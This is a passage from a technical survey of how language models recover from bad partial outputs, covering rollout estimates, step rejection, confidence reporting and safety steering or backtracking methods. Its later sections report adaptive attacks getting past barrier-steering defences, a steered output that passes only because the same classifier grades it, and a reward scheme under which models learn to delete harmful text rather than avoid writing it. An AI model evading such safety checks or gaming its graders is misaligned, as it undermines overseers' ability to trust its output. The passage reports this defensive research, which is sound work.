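The order in which a text is written can make a prefix hard to complete. In an example from *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025), a document gives a large number m and then its prime factors. A program can produce such documents quickly by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A model that writes from left to right has to factor m once it reaches "The prime factors of m are", and no known method factors large numbers quickly on an ordinary computer.

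Finding the most probable output is also NP-hard. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) constructs a model that writes random values for a formula's variables and stops at once if they make the formula true. Otherwise, it continues in a way that makes the complete output less probable. If any values make the formula true, the most probable output contains such values, so finding that output means solving the formula.

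JSON is still easy to check, because its grammar can't express a formula's hidden dependence on later values. For harder standards, designers can either accept a checker that is sometimes wrong or use a search that backtracks. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) describes backtracking, which classical satisfiability programs use, as an exhaustive form of looking ahead. Where no exact checker exists, a system may have to rely on learned estimates of success.

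### Completable for ever, finished never

A decoder can keep every prefix completable and still never finish, like the shopping agent that keeps putting off checkout. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* that this can happen even when plain sampling from the language model is certain to stop. Suppose the end token has a probability of 0.01 at every step. Plain sampling then stops after 100 tokens on average. But if the end token always ranks last, a decoder that discards the least likely tokens never picks it, so the text never ends.

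The theorem covers four common decoding methods. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token, and beam search keeps a few of the most likely prefixes. Top-k sampling draws from the k most likely tokens, while nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold. The proof uses an artificial model, but experiments with trained models suggested that the problem also occurs in practice. Welleck and colleagues propose always keeping the end token available when sampling, or building the model so that the end token's probability keeps rising until it is the most likely token.

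With a grammar mask, generation may never end even if the model always keeps the end token as a candidate. If the model keeps opening brackets and there is no length limit, every prefix can still be completed, but the mask blocks the end token at every step because brackets remain open. A length limit solves this if the checker takes it into account. With a limit of six symbols, an exact checker allows only three closing brackets after `(((`, followed by the end token.

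## Measuring whether a partial line of reasoning can recover

A checker can decide exactly whether unfinished JSON still has a valid ending, but nothing comparable exists for most reasoning. One well-known argument is that a long answer from a language model will almost certainly go wrong anyway. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, put the argument on a single slide. Suppose each new token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

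(1 − e)ⁿ

The chance of success shrinks towards zero as n grows, as it does whenever a small risk is repeated many times. The slide concludes that models that write one token at a time "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had been making the argument since at least 2023, according to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025). In a thread copied onto a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he calls the slides an opening statement for a philosophical debate and adds that training can reduce e but can't eliminate the problem. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports the same slogan from September 2025. LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview that treating errors as independent is a strong assumption, according to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025).

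A language model learns from text that people wrote, but when it generates, it has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) applies a result from imitation learning to this problem. If the average error per step is ε, the total error over T steps lies between εT, when errors don't build on each other, and εT², in the worst case. Where a model falls in that range depends on what happens after a mistake.

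### Adding a chance of repair

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind LeCun's formula: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error is ever repaired. As an alternative, Miranda proposes a model with two states, on track and off track. At each step, a text that is on track leaves with probability e, and one that is off track returns with probability r. In the long run, the share of steps spent on track is

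r / (e + r)

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, that is about 91%. The table compares this with LeCun's case and a mixed case, in which one error in ten cannot be repaired and the others have the same 0.1 chance of repair at every step.

| Step | On track, no repair | On track, every error repairable | On track, one error in ten beyond repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 94% | 93% |
| 100 | 37% | 91% | 84% |
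| 1,000 | 0.004% | 91% | 37% |

In the mixed case, the exponential decline returns but is about ten times slower. Over a long run, the outcome depends on how often the model enters a dead end, not on how often it makes a mistake.

LeCun's wording describes dead ends. By definition, a text that has left the set of correct answers has no correct continuation, so the "no repair" assumption holds. But e must then be the rate at which the model enters dead ends, which may be far lower than the rate at which it makes ordinary mistakes, since mistakes can usually be corrected later in a long enough text. The argument is alarming only if dead ends are as common as ordinary mistakes.

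The 91% is also different from the chance of a flawless text, which is still 37% after 100 steps. The 91% is the relevant figure if only the final answer counts, and the 37% is relevant if someone will act on each line as it appears.

Much the same dispute appears in the comments on a forum post, *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*. One commenter argues that written-out reasoning refutes LeCun outright, because a model can revise a wrong estimate, so the probability of error can fall as the text grows. (*Beyond Exponential Decay* credits this reply to Gwern.) Another commenter answers that a deeper problem remains, because the longer a model writes, the less its text resembles its training data, and human writing contains few examples of how to recover from a language model's mistakes. The original poster replies that a text can be very improbable as human writing and still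 make sense.

Repair may also get harder as mistakes pile up. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which every earlier error left in the text raises the chance of another, so that the error rate at step t is about q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹. If q and c are both 0.01, the rate rises from 1% at the first step to 2.7% at the hundredth. The paper offers this as intuition and doesn't fit it to data. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence consistent with this. It found that accuracy on long repetitive tasks drops sharply, typically between 10 and 300 items, because errors accumulate faster than they would if they were independent.

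Miranda proposes fitting the two-state model to real success rates but reports no results. The arguments on either side don't determine r, so it has to be measured.

### What a rollout count can and can't settle

The usual method is to freeze a prefix, have the model complete it many times, and count how many of these completions, called *rollouts*, end with the right answer. The share that succeed estimates the prefix's recoverability under that model and decoder, but does not measure whether the prefix is in the capture basin.

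If 12 of 16 rollouts succeed, the estimated chance of success is 75%, with a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 16), or about 11 points. If none of the 16 succeed, the true chance could still be as high as 17% at the 95% confidence level, so failures alone never prove that a prefix is a dead end.

Often the question is whether one particular step did damage, and that means comparing two noisy estimates, one from before the step and one from after it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of size δ around an average success rate μ, each estimate needs about

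2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × μ(1 − μ) / δ²

rollouts. For a change of 0.05 around 0.5, that is about 1,600. A line of reasoning with 15 steps has 16 places to measure, so checking every step this closely would take more than 25,000 complete continuations. A change of 0.7 needs only about eight rollouts at each end.

Even a perfect estimate of later success wouldn't show whether a step is correct. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) object to training step-checkers on rollout counts because the resulting score reflects what the model does later. A wrong step gets a high score if the model usually corrects it, and a sound step gets a low score if the model can't finish the problem. They prefer to judge a chain of reasoning by its worst step. That suits someone looking for the first error, but someone deciding whether to continue needs to measure later success.

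### Self-Step Rejection

In *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) encountered these sample sizes when they tried to teach a model to discard its own harmful steps. They measured this kind of recoverability for three open-weight models on contest mathematics.

In one run by Qwen3-14B, estimated recoverability fell from 89% to 19%, but no single step produced a drop that could be distinguished from noise. The average change per step was about 5 points. Across the three models, with 16 rollouts on each side of a step, only 2.3% to 24.0% of the changes between neighbouring prefixes were statistically clear. The overall 70-point loss in the Qwen run is easy to detect with 16 rollouts.

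A decline in a run doesn't show that resampling a step would help, so Xiong and colleagues also sampled 27 different next steps from a single prefix, with 16 rollouts for each. The median recoverability was 94%, and only two candidates were at 50% or below. In their wider measurements, 6% to 11.5% of candidates were clearly worse than the best one. A decoder can therefore accept most steps and use extra computation only on the few bad ones.

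Self-Step Rejection labels training examples by cumulative loss. For each problem, it estimates the model's chance of success before any reasoning and sets a barrier 30% below that, so a problem with a 90% chance gets a barrier at 63%. It then goes through a sampled solution step by step, running 8 rollouts at each step and adding more, up to 16, while the estimate is too close to the barrier to tell which side it falls on.

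- A step that leaves recoverability clearly above the barrier gets the label "accept".
- The first step that leaves it clearly below gets "reject", and labelling stops there.
- A step that is still unclear after 16 rollouts gets no label.

Labelling stops at the first rejection because even a sound step taken after it would be below the barrier as a result of the earlier error. Labelling that step "reject" would teach the model to reject sound steps. When Xiong and colleagues labelled every step below the barrier "reject", accuracy with Qwen3-14B fell from 64.6% to 57.1% and the model used more tokens.

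An estimate qualifies as "clearly" different from the barrier if it differs by more than one standard error. This is a weak test, since a step lying exactly on the barrier would pass it by chance about a third of the time. Many individual labels are probably wrong, but training can average out much of this noise.

The labels train a *gate*, a small set of extra weights that the software switches on only to score a proposed step. Part of the training compares accepted and rejected steps from the same prefix, so that the gate can't succeed just by recognising hard problems or long solutions. A final round of reinforcement learning rewards the gate when the complete solution is right. In use, the model proposes a step of up to 2,048 tokens, which the gate accepts or rejects. After a rejection, the model tries again from the same prefix. The limits are eight attempts at each position and twelve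 rejections for each problem.

The table gives average accuracy on five sets of contest problems (293 problems in total) and the number of tokens generated relative to a single attempt.

| Method | Qwen3-14B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 54.5% (1×) | 25.1% (1×) | 56.7% (1×) |
| Rejecting steps at random | 54.5% (1.14×) | 20.9% (1.26×) | 60.3% (1.14×) |
| Self-Step Rejection | 64.6% (1.21×) | 30.5% (1.40×) | 66.8% (1.28×) |
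| Best method using several full solutions | 65.1% (8.24×) | 32.5% (8.06×) | 70.6% (7.34×) |

The method gains 5.4 to 10.1 points over a single attempt and uses 1.21 to 1.40 times as many tokens. The comparison with random rejection is the most informative, because it shows that drawing again explains little of the improvement on its own. Methods that generate about eight complete solutions and choose among them do somewhat better but use several times as many tokens.

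The token counts leave out scoring, but this seems to add little time, since a full evaluation with Qwen3-14B took 1.26 hours instead of 1.09. Training the gate took about 200 hours on a multi-GPU machine for each model. Step size also mattered a great deal. With steps of 256 or 512 tokens, accuracy returned to that of a single attempt. The gate's score measures confidence that a step should be accepted, so it can't be used as an estimate of the chance of success.

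All of this concerns mathematics with checkable answers. If no program can grade the ending, as with an essay, a person or another model would have to grade thousands of rollouts to produce the labels.

### Before the mistake and after it

Rollouts can start just before an error or just after it. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* started them from the last valid step and found a correct continuation for more than 20% of failed runs. Because the mistake was no longer in the text, this result helps with choosing where to cut a failed trace but doesn't show whether the model could have repaired the mistake after making it.

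More sampling could also raise the 20%, since one success is enough for a run to count. The study covered only one 1.5-billion-parameter model and used Gemini 3 Pro to locate the errors, with people checking its work. More than 85% of the errors Gemini located were in the first 30% of the run.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) instead tested partial solutions with the mistake left in. Four models with 7 to 15 billion parameters made 15,200 attempts at school and competition mathematics. Theron kept only the problems that a model solved sometimes but not always, so the failures can't be explained by the problems being too hard. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first error in each flawed solution; on a public test set, it found the exact step 85% of the time. Theron cut the solutions right after that step and let each model continue eight times from each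 cut.

The share of continuations that still reached the right answer was 21.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, 13.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, 6.6% for Mistral-7B and 3.0% for Phi-4. From sound prefixes of similar length, the same models succeeded about 70% to 94% of the time. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the sound prefixes came from solutions that had ended correctly. Even so, for these models one wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, largely as LeCun's formula predicts. None of the four is a newer reasoning model that learned to double-check its work through reinforcement learning.

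A correct final answer doesn't prove that the model repaired an error, either. Of the 2,017 solutions in which the judge found an error, 231 still reached the correct answer. In some of these, the model may have found and corrected the error, while in others a second error may have cancelled the first. A program that checks only the final answer counts both as recoveries.

### Recovering from someone else's reasoning

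Another way to measure repair is to damage the reasoning on purpose. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, took problems that a model could already solve, kept the first part of its reasoning, and then pasted in the opening fifth of what the same model had written about a different problem. The model had to continue from there, and it would answer the wrong question if it simply followed the inserted text.

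The experiment covered 15 open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On problems that all of them normally solved every time, the average success rate after the distraction was 74.9% in mathematics and 59.1% in coding. A model's skill at the original task was a poor predictor of how often it recovered. AM-Thinking-32B had the best mathematics score of the 15, at 82.6%, but recovered only 33.4% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B scored 59.9% and recovered 98.4% of the time.

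The damage was greatest when the distraction came at the very start. Models often begin by restating the question, so Li and Goyal tried keeping that first paragraph in place. The recovery rate then rose above 83.5% for every model except AM-Thinking-32B and LIMO-32B, which stayed below 60%. The restatement only repeats what is in the prompt, but it seems to give the model something to return to.

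Training strongly affected how well models recovered. Li and Goyal trained small models to imitate only correct solutions from one of three larger models. Students of AM-Thinking-32B were markedly worse at recovering than students of the other two, although they did about equally well on ordinary problems. Subsequent reinforcement learning raised their recovery rate by 15 to 29 points and closed the gap. Li and Goyal suggest that imitation shows a model only successful attempts, whereas reinforcement learning also exposes it to attempts that are going badly.

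Pasted-in text about a different problem is an unusual mistake, though. It may be easier to notice than a subtle error the model made itself, or harder to ignore because there is so much of it. The test measures how well a model returns to a task after an interruption, which a model could do well while still missing its own sign errors.

Li and Goyal also ran the opposite experiment. They gave ten of the weaker models the beginnings of a stronger model's correct solutions to mathematics problems that the weaker models almost never solved alone. On the problems common to all ten, no model succeeded more than 9.2% of the time. The stronger model had reached correct answers from those same prefixes, so whether a prefix is recoverable can depend heavily on which model continues it.

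### Losing a right answer by continuing

Besides continuing from a mistake, a model can reach the right answer and then reason its way to a wrong one. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) distinguishes two probabilities at each point in a run. The *commitment* is the probability that the answer is right if the model has to give it now. The *verdict* is the probability that the answer will be right if the model keeps going, which is what rollouts estimate. When the commitment is higher than the verdict, stopping gives the model a better chance of being right.

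Deciding whether to stop a run requires comparing its chance of ending correctly if continued with its chance of being correct if stopped now. Suppose two runs each have a 50% chance of ending correctly if continued. If the first has a 75% chance of being correct if stopped now, and the second has a 25% chance, the first should stop and the second should continue.

Tracking the verdict over time doesn't help either, because it can stay flat while the model is on its way to abandoning a right answer. If the verdict is an accurate forecast, it already accounts for what the model is likely to do next, so on average it neither rises nor falls. If we could predict that it would be lower later, it should already be lower now.

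In the Self-Step Rejection study, Xiong and colleagues report that average recoverability declines with depth in the runs they examined. For the same reason, an accurate forecast can't decline on average over all runs, so the trend must come from something else, such as easy runs finishing early and dropping out of the average. Recoverability can still fall within individual runs.

To measure the harm of continuing past a right answer directly, Zhou and colleagues stopped a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model every 512 tokens and asked for its answer. They identified 379 points where the model first gave the right answer, without looking at how the run ended, and sampled four fresh continuations from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on average, with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 5.2. At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the right answer. The losses were concentrated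 in a few problems. In a separate set of repeated runs, the ten worst of 367 problems accounted for 40% of all changes from a right answer to a wrong one.

That is a much smaller effect than the usual graphs suggest. Researchers often plot accuracy against the length of reasoning, using only the runs still going at each length, and the curve tends to fall. It can fall even when no answer changes, because runs with the right answer finish and leave the sample. If three of four runs have the right answer and two of those three finish, accuracy among the remaining runs drops from 75% to 50%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy among unfinished runs fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Changes in the runs' answers raised it by 8.5 points, while the departure of finished runs lowered it by 16.8 points.

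*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* found a similar pattern, with wrong solutions much longer than right ones, but drew the opposite conclusion, that extra computation on long runs brings limited benefit. Length may just be a sign of a hard problem, in which case cutting the run short wouldn't improve the answer.

Even a perfect stopping rule, one that knew the right answers, would have gained this model only 1.8 points and a larger 7-billion-parameter model 2.5. It would also have cut token use by about 39%, which is a better reason to stop early. Zhou and colleagues tested only mathematics and models of up to 8 billion parameters. Continuing might do more harm in open-ended tasks with no checkable answer.

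In another experiment, they inserted a false correction at 90 of the points, telling the model that it had made an error and supplying a wrong answer. The model was right only 32.2% of the time when forced to answer at once, but 93.6% of the time when allowed to continue, which was almost the same as without the false correction. A monitor that looked only at the current answer would have judged many of these runs to be failing even though they later recovered.

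### Whether a model can tell that it is off track

Rollouts are too slow to run at every step of ordinary use, so it would help if a model could report how likely its solution was to succeed. After each step, Theron asked the four models how confident they were in that step and in the solution so far. At the first error, their average confidence in the solution was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence in the solution fell by ten points or more at fewer than 9% of errors for Llama and fewer than 2% for the other three.

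One way to score models' confidence reports is to pair a wrong step with a sound one from the same position in a solution and count how often the wrong step has the lower confidence. Guessing would score 50%, and the models scored between 50.0% and 56.1%.

The models did respond to doubt inserted from outside. Theron replaced their stated confidence with either 95% or 10% and let them continue. The table shows how often they then reached the right answer.

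| Model | After an error, 95% | After an error, 10% | After a sound step, 95% | After a sound step, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

Inserting low confidence helped after a real mistake but did damage after a sound step, so a monitor that inserts doubt is useful only if enough of its alarms are correct. The minimum share of correct alarms is the loss on sound steps divided by the sum of that loss and the gain on errors. For Llama this is 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0), or about 56%. Theron's figure is about 36% for Qwen and about 67% for Mistral. The thresholds for Llama and Mistral are probably too low, because the gains and losses were measured against an inserted confidence of 95%. Measured against the confidence the model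 itself wrote, Mistral's gain after an error falls from 3.7 points to 1.8.

A model's activations, the numbers passing through its layers as it works, may be more informative than what it writes. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) used 300 synthetic conversations in which an assistant tries to guess a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs. They compared Qwen3-8B's activations just before and just after the assistant satisfied a rule it had worked out. The average difference defines a direction in the activations, which they call the *value axis*.

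On competition mathematics, readings along this axis were lower in runs where the model backtracked, and they dropped just before it wrote something like "Wait". They were higher when the model later said its answer was correct. Pushing the activations up along the axis made the model backtrack less, and pushing them down made it backtrack more. So the axis affects what the model does and isn't merely a by-product of its confidence.

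However, the mathematics tests compared the axis with Qwen's confidence in its answers, and a model can be confident and wrong. They therefore don't establish that the axis tracks the chance of success. The coding tests did compare correct programs with broken ones, and the correct ones got higher readings on average. But the gap was larger when the researchers only replaced variable names with single letters, which doesn't change how a program works, than when they used programs with logical bugs. The axis evidently responds to how tidy code looks as well as to whether it works.

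Training can also change the readings for reasons unrelated to whether a program will work. Jiang and colleagues trained copies of the model to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit". When these copies had to use the word in variable names, they wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as the original model did when pushed towards high confidence.

Self-Step Rejection suggests that some of the missing information can be extracted from the model. Its gate uses the same model that wrote the step and identifies bad steps well enough to raise accuracy by several points, but only after training on thousands of rollouts. Theron's models had no such training and were just asked to state a number. The two studies used different models, so it is unclear whether a trained gate would catch the errors that Theron's models made while stating 95% confidence or more.

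## Text generators that steer away or go back

When a monitor flags a half-written answer, the software can change what comes next (*steering*), or it can delete some of the text and try again. Steering keeps the text already written, so it works only if that text still has an acceptable continuation. Deleting text returns the generator to an earlier point, which may have better continuations, but it takes time and doesn't help once somebody has read the deleted text.

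### Pushing the model off a bad course

BRT-Align, the system that Karnik and Bansal built to forecast offensive endings, is a steering method. The initials stand for *backward reachable tube*, the set of states from which a system will enter a failure region within a given time. The method works like this:

1. The software reads the language model's hidden state, the list of numbers that one of its layers (the twentieth) produces for the newest token. It treats this list as the state of the whole system.
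2. A classifier trained on about 58 million tweets gives the probability c that the text so far is offensive. The margin to failure is ℓ = 0.5 − c.
3. A small neural network predicts from the hidden state the lowest margin that the text will reach before it ends.
4. If the prediction is above a threshold, the software does nothing. Otherwise it tries out random changes to the hidden state and applies the one with the best prediction.

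Suppose the margins after four successive tokens are 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1. A perfect forecaster outputs −0.2 after each of the first three tokens, so it flags the problem two tokens before the text turns offensive.

With Llama2-7b, the forecaster flagged 98.5% of the responses that ended offensively, but also 25% of the inoffensive ones. About 14% of Llama2-7b's responses to one set of test prompts were offensive. At that rate, about 39% of the forecaster's flags would be correct. A simpler version, trained only on how each response ended, flagged 96% of the offensive responses and 16% of the inoffensive ones, so about half of its flags would be correct at the same rate.

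The first flag came at about the 7th to 12th token on average, depending on the model. Karnik and Bansal describe this as 7 to 10 tokens of advance warning, but a flag's position in a response doesn't show how far ahead of the offensive words it came.

The steering experiments used five open-weight models. The first column of results covers only prompts that had led to offensive responses, and the other two cover all prompts.

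| Model | Offensive responses fixed | All inoffensive, before | All inoffensive, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 84.8% | 92.0% | 96.8% |
| Llama2-7b | 73.1% | 90.1% | 95.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 69.4% | 92.5% | 96.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 54.0% | 96.1% | 97.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.4% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

The models' overall figures are at least a point lower than their rates of fixed offensive responses imply. Fixing 84.8% of Qwen2's offensive responses, for example, should have raised its overall figure to nearly 99%. Pushes triggered by false alarms may have made some harmless responses offensive, though differences in how the results were averaged could also contribute.

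The pushes aren't always small. For Qwen2-1.5B, the software could apply a push of length 100, while the longest hidden state had length 80. With Llama2-7b the pushes were small by comparison, but one steered response still contained a question about how you would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". It counted as a success because the tweet classifier that supplied the training signal also scored the results.

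### "Will fail" and "cannot be saved"

Karnik and Bansal define the tube as the states from which the text turns offensive *whatever* pushes the software applies. The matching value function, V(z), is the safety value function from the car example, with pushes in place of braking. If V(z) ≤ 0, no permitted push can save the text. But the network learns something else:

V₀(z) = the lowest future margin if nobody intervenes

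Doing nothing is one of the permitted policies, so V₀ can't be higher than V. A positive V₀ therefore means that the text is outside the tube. If V₀ is negative, the text will turn offensive if left alone, but another permitted policy might still prevent that.

Steering saved about 85% of Qwen2's failing responses by the classifier's standard, so the states where steering began in those cases can't have been in the tube. Software that stopped at every flag, treating it as proof that failure was unavoidable, would have discarded those responses.

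V₀ is still a reasonable guide for choosing a push, because it estimates what the model will do on its own afterwards. But the network was trained on hidden states from ordinary text. A large push may produce a hidden state unlike any of those, so the forecast may be wrong.

### Barriers

Another way to steer is to limit how quickly the state may approach failure. A *control barrier function* b is zero or positive in a safe region and negative outside it. The controller has to satisfy

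rate of change of b ≥ −αb

With α = 0.1, b can fall no faster than 0.1 when b = 1, and no faster than 0.02 when b = 0.2. When b = 0 it cannot fall, so a continuous system that obeys the rule never leaves the region. If b is negative, the rule makes it rise, and a larger α makes it rise faster.

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, trained neural networks to serve as barriers on a language model's hidden states. They labelled every token of a harmful response as unsafe, including harmless opening words, so the barrier can detect early signs of harm. When a token would violate the barrier's condition, a formula gives the smallest change to the hidden state that satisfies it. This takes 2.4 milliseconds per steered token, compared with 191 for an earlier method that searches for the change step by step.

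Their theorem guarantees that the corrected state satisfies the barrier rule if the barrier is smooth and the hidden state moves as the controller directs during that step. In this simplified model, the controller can move the hidden state in any direction, so almost any region is viable. Whether text from inside the region can end well depends entirely on what the barrier learned from its training labels. Tran and colleagues say that the guarantee covers the learned boundary, not the generated text.

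In tests on four models, adversarial prompts obtained harmful output 6% to 51% of the time without barrier steering and 0% to 1.3% of the time with it. Attacks designed to adapt to the defence succeeded more often, from 1.6% of the time with Llama2-7B to 53% with Gemma-2-9B.

The harm to ordinary answers varied. Refusals of harmless prompts rose by 0.6 to 4 percentage points. Scores on school mathematics hardly changed for two models and fell slightly for a third, but Qwen2-1.5B's score dropped from 24.9% to 13.0%. Raising α from 0.01 to 1 on that model cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 25% to 3% but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 29% to 77%.

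A barrier also lets the state sit right at the edge of the safe region, where a small error could push it over. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, add a penalty that grows without limit as the clearance h falls towards a minimum ε:

log(h / (h − ε))

With ε = 0.1, the penalty rises from 0.7 at a clearance of 0.2 to 4.6 at 0.101. Singh and colleagues prove that the clearance never falls below its starting value or a chosen target, whichever is lower. But the proof is for an idealised language model in which depth is continuous and treated as time, and the controller can change the first token's representation by any amount. The model leaves out rounding and the random choice of tokens, so they make no claim about deployed systems.

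### Filtering tokens by their chance of a safe ending

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) filter tokens instead of altering hidden states in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*. They define the value of a prefix as the probability that the original model will finish it safely without intervention. This is recoverability under the running policy. The decoder draws tokens as usual but rejects any that would bring the value below a threshold c.

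Suppose c is 0.3 and three possible tokens lead to values of 0.95, 0.6 and 0.1. The filter removes only the third. The other two keep their relative probabilities, although the first is clearly safer. Weighting every token by its chance of success would change the model's choices more often.

If the values are exact, the filter can't reach a dead end. The value of a prefix is the average of the values one token later, so a prefix with a value of at least c has at least one next token with a value of at least c. A finished text has a value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is unsafe, so any positive threshold rules out the unsafe ones. A filter with exact values would therefore always end safely if the prompt's value is at least c. Einbinder and colleagues prove a weaker result, that the chance of a safe ending never falls below c.

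They also limit how often the filter interferes with responses that would have been safe anyway. Imagine 1,000 responses to one prompt, of which 900 would end safely. With c = 0.3, when a response's value first drops below the threshold, its chance of ending safely is less than 30%. Among the responses that ever drop that low, there are therefore fewer than three safe ones for every seven unsafe ones. At most 100 are unsafe, so the filter disturbs at most 42 of the 900 safe ones, or less than 5%. If p is the original chance of a safe response, the general bound for one prompt is

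c / (1 − c) × (1 − p) / p

In practice, a small network estimates the values, and the decoder tries only a limited number of tokens. If all of them fail, it takes the one with the highest estimate, which may be below the threshold. The method no longer guarantees a safe ending, but its limit on needless changes can still hold because the developers can set the threshold using a separate sample of safe responses.

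On three sets of test prompts, the filter raised the share of harmless responses from 84% to 93.5%, from 76% to 93.5% and from 86% to 92.5%. A method that reweights tokens reached 90.5%, 79.5% and 88.5%. The filter is meant to leave ordinary answers alone, but its settings in these runs allowed it to change 45%, 85% and 65% of the responses that were already safe, which are high rates, and in the tests its actual rate of needless changes closely followed the allowed rate.

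### Deleting the bad part

All these methods keep the text written so far. The simplest way to go back is a *reset token*, a special token that a model learns to produce when its answer has gone wrong. The software then discards the answer and the model starts again. This is fine after a bad opening sentence, but it wastes pages of correct code when only one comment is offensive.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) trained models to delete only part of an answer. The model produces a token naming the type of problem, then a command to delete the last X tokens, and continues writing. An earlier method made the model repeat the bad passage before replacing it. Using the delete command instead saved about 73 tokens per correction, or roughly 2.5 to 3.5 seconds on a hosted model.

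The command removes text only from what the user sees. The model's input still contains the deleted passage, which may help the model avoid writing the same thing again but may also keep influencing what it writes. The next sentence has to make sense to a reader who never saw the passage.

Sel and colleagues created training examples by inserting harmful passages into good answers, so they knew where each deletion should start and how the answer should continue. They then used reinforcement learning, with a second language model judging the results.

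| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| No harmful text and no deletion | +1 |
| Harmful text deleted, the rest safe and useful | +1 |
| Harmful text deleted, the rest unsafe, incoherent or useless | −0.2 |
| Harmless text deleted | −0.5 |
| Harmful text left in | −1 |

A repaired answer gets the same reward as a clean one, so once a model can repair its answers reliably, the rewards don't discourage it from writing harmful text in the first place. One test suggests that this is a real concern. The original model gave harmful answers to 24% of a set of harmful requests, and the trained model to 1%. Without the ability to delete text, the trained model gave harmful answers to 18%, so most of the improvement came from deleting harmful text rather than writing less of it.

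Across five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the full training reduced the share of harmful answers from 24–28% to 1–2%. Without reinforcement learning, the inserted examples reduced it to 14–17%. In a test with adversarial prompts, the rate fell from 68–81% to 3–7%. Scores on four general benchmarks stayed within 0.3 points of the original for the two models tested.

### Cutting a failed solution and redirecting it

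A model that has gone wrong may be bad at choosing how far to go back. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) used a separate small network to make that choice.

They began with failed attempts by Qwen3-4B at problems from AIME 2026, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. They cut each attempt at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each point. In the attempts they show, continuations from the early cuts had a high success rate, which then fell sharply and stayed low. Cutting just before the fall keeps the useful work and discards what follows.

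UPTURN first uses a small classifier to pick out finished attempts that are probably wrong. A second network chooses a paragraph break, and UPTURN deletes everything after it, adds the user message "Resolve this concisely.", and lets the model continue. The original model needs no further training. The second network learns where to cut by trying several places in each failed attempt and seeing which ones lead to correct answers most often.

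The form of the message mattered. In one example, the model was stuck in a loop, rechecking the same work. It returned to the loop when it continued from the cut with nothing added, or when the software added the instruction to the model's own reasoning. It reached the right answer when the same words came as a user message. Even an empty user message raised average accuracy.

The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2026. Both methods could generate up to 32 times per problem.

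| Model | Plain attempts | Cut and redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.7% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.7% | 47.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 35.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 27.4% | 49.4% |

Average accuracy over six sets of mathematics problems rose from 37.1% to 55.3%. In a timed test, UPTURN generated 36% fewer tokens than the plain attempts and took 15% less time.

Much of this gain seems to come from stopping the models before they reached the limit of 8,192 tokens per attempt. In the timed test, the average plain attempt used 7,680. When Jeon and colleagues tripled the limit, the advantage disappeared for both Qwen3 models, though DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B kept a gain of 7 points. The new message also closes any unfinished reasoning section. For the DeepSeek model, which gained most, it starts the next reply with an empty reasoning section, which may lead the model to answer directly.

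The number of tokens left is part of the state, like the number of removals left in the shop. A solution that has used 7,000 tokens and still needs 3,000 is a dead end under a limit of 8,192 but not under a limit of 24,576. Under the smaller limit, cutting it back to 4,000 tokens can make it recoverable again, even if the cut corrects no errors.

### Practising on failed beginnings

If the software can't delete a mistake, the model has to recover with the mistake still in the text. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a capable model little practice at this. If it gets a problem right 127 times out of 128, then 88% of the time a batch of 16 attempts contains no failure. All 16 get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them.

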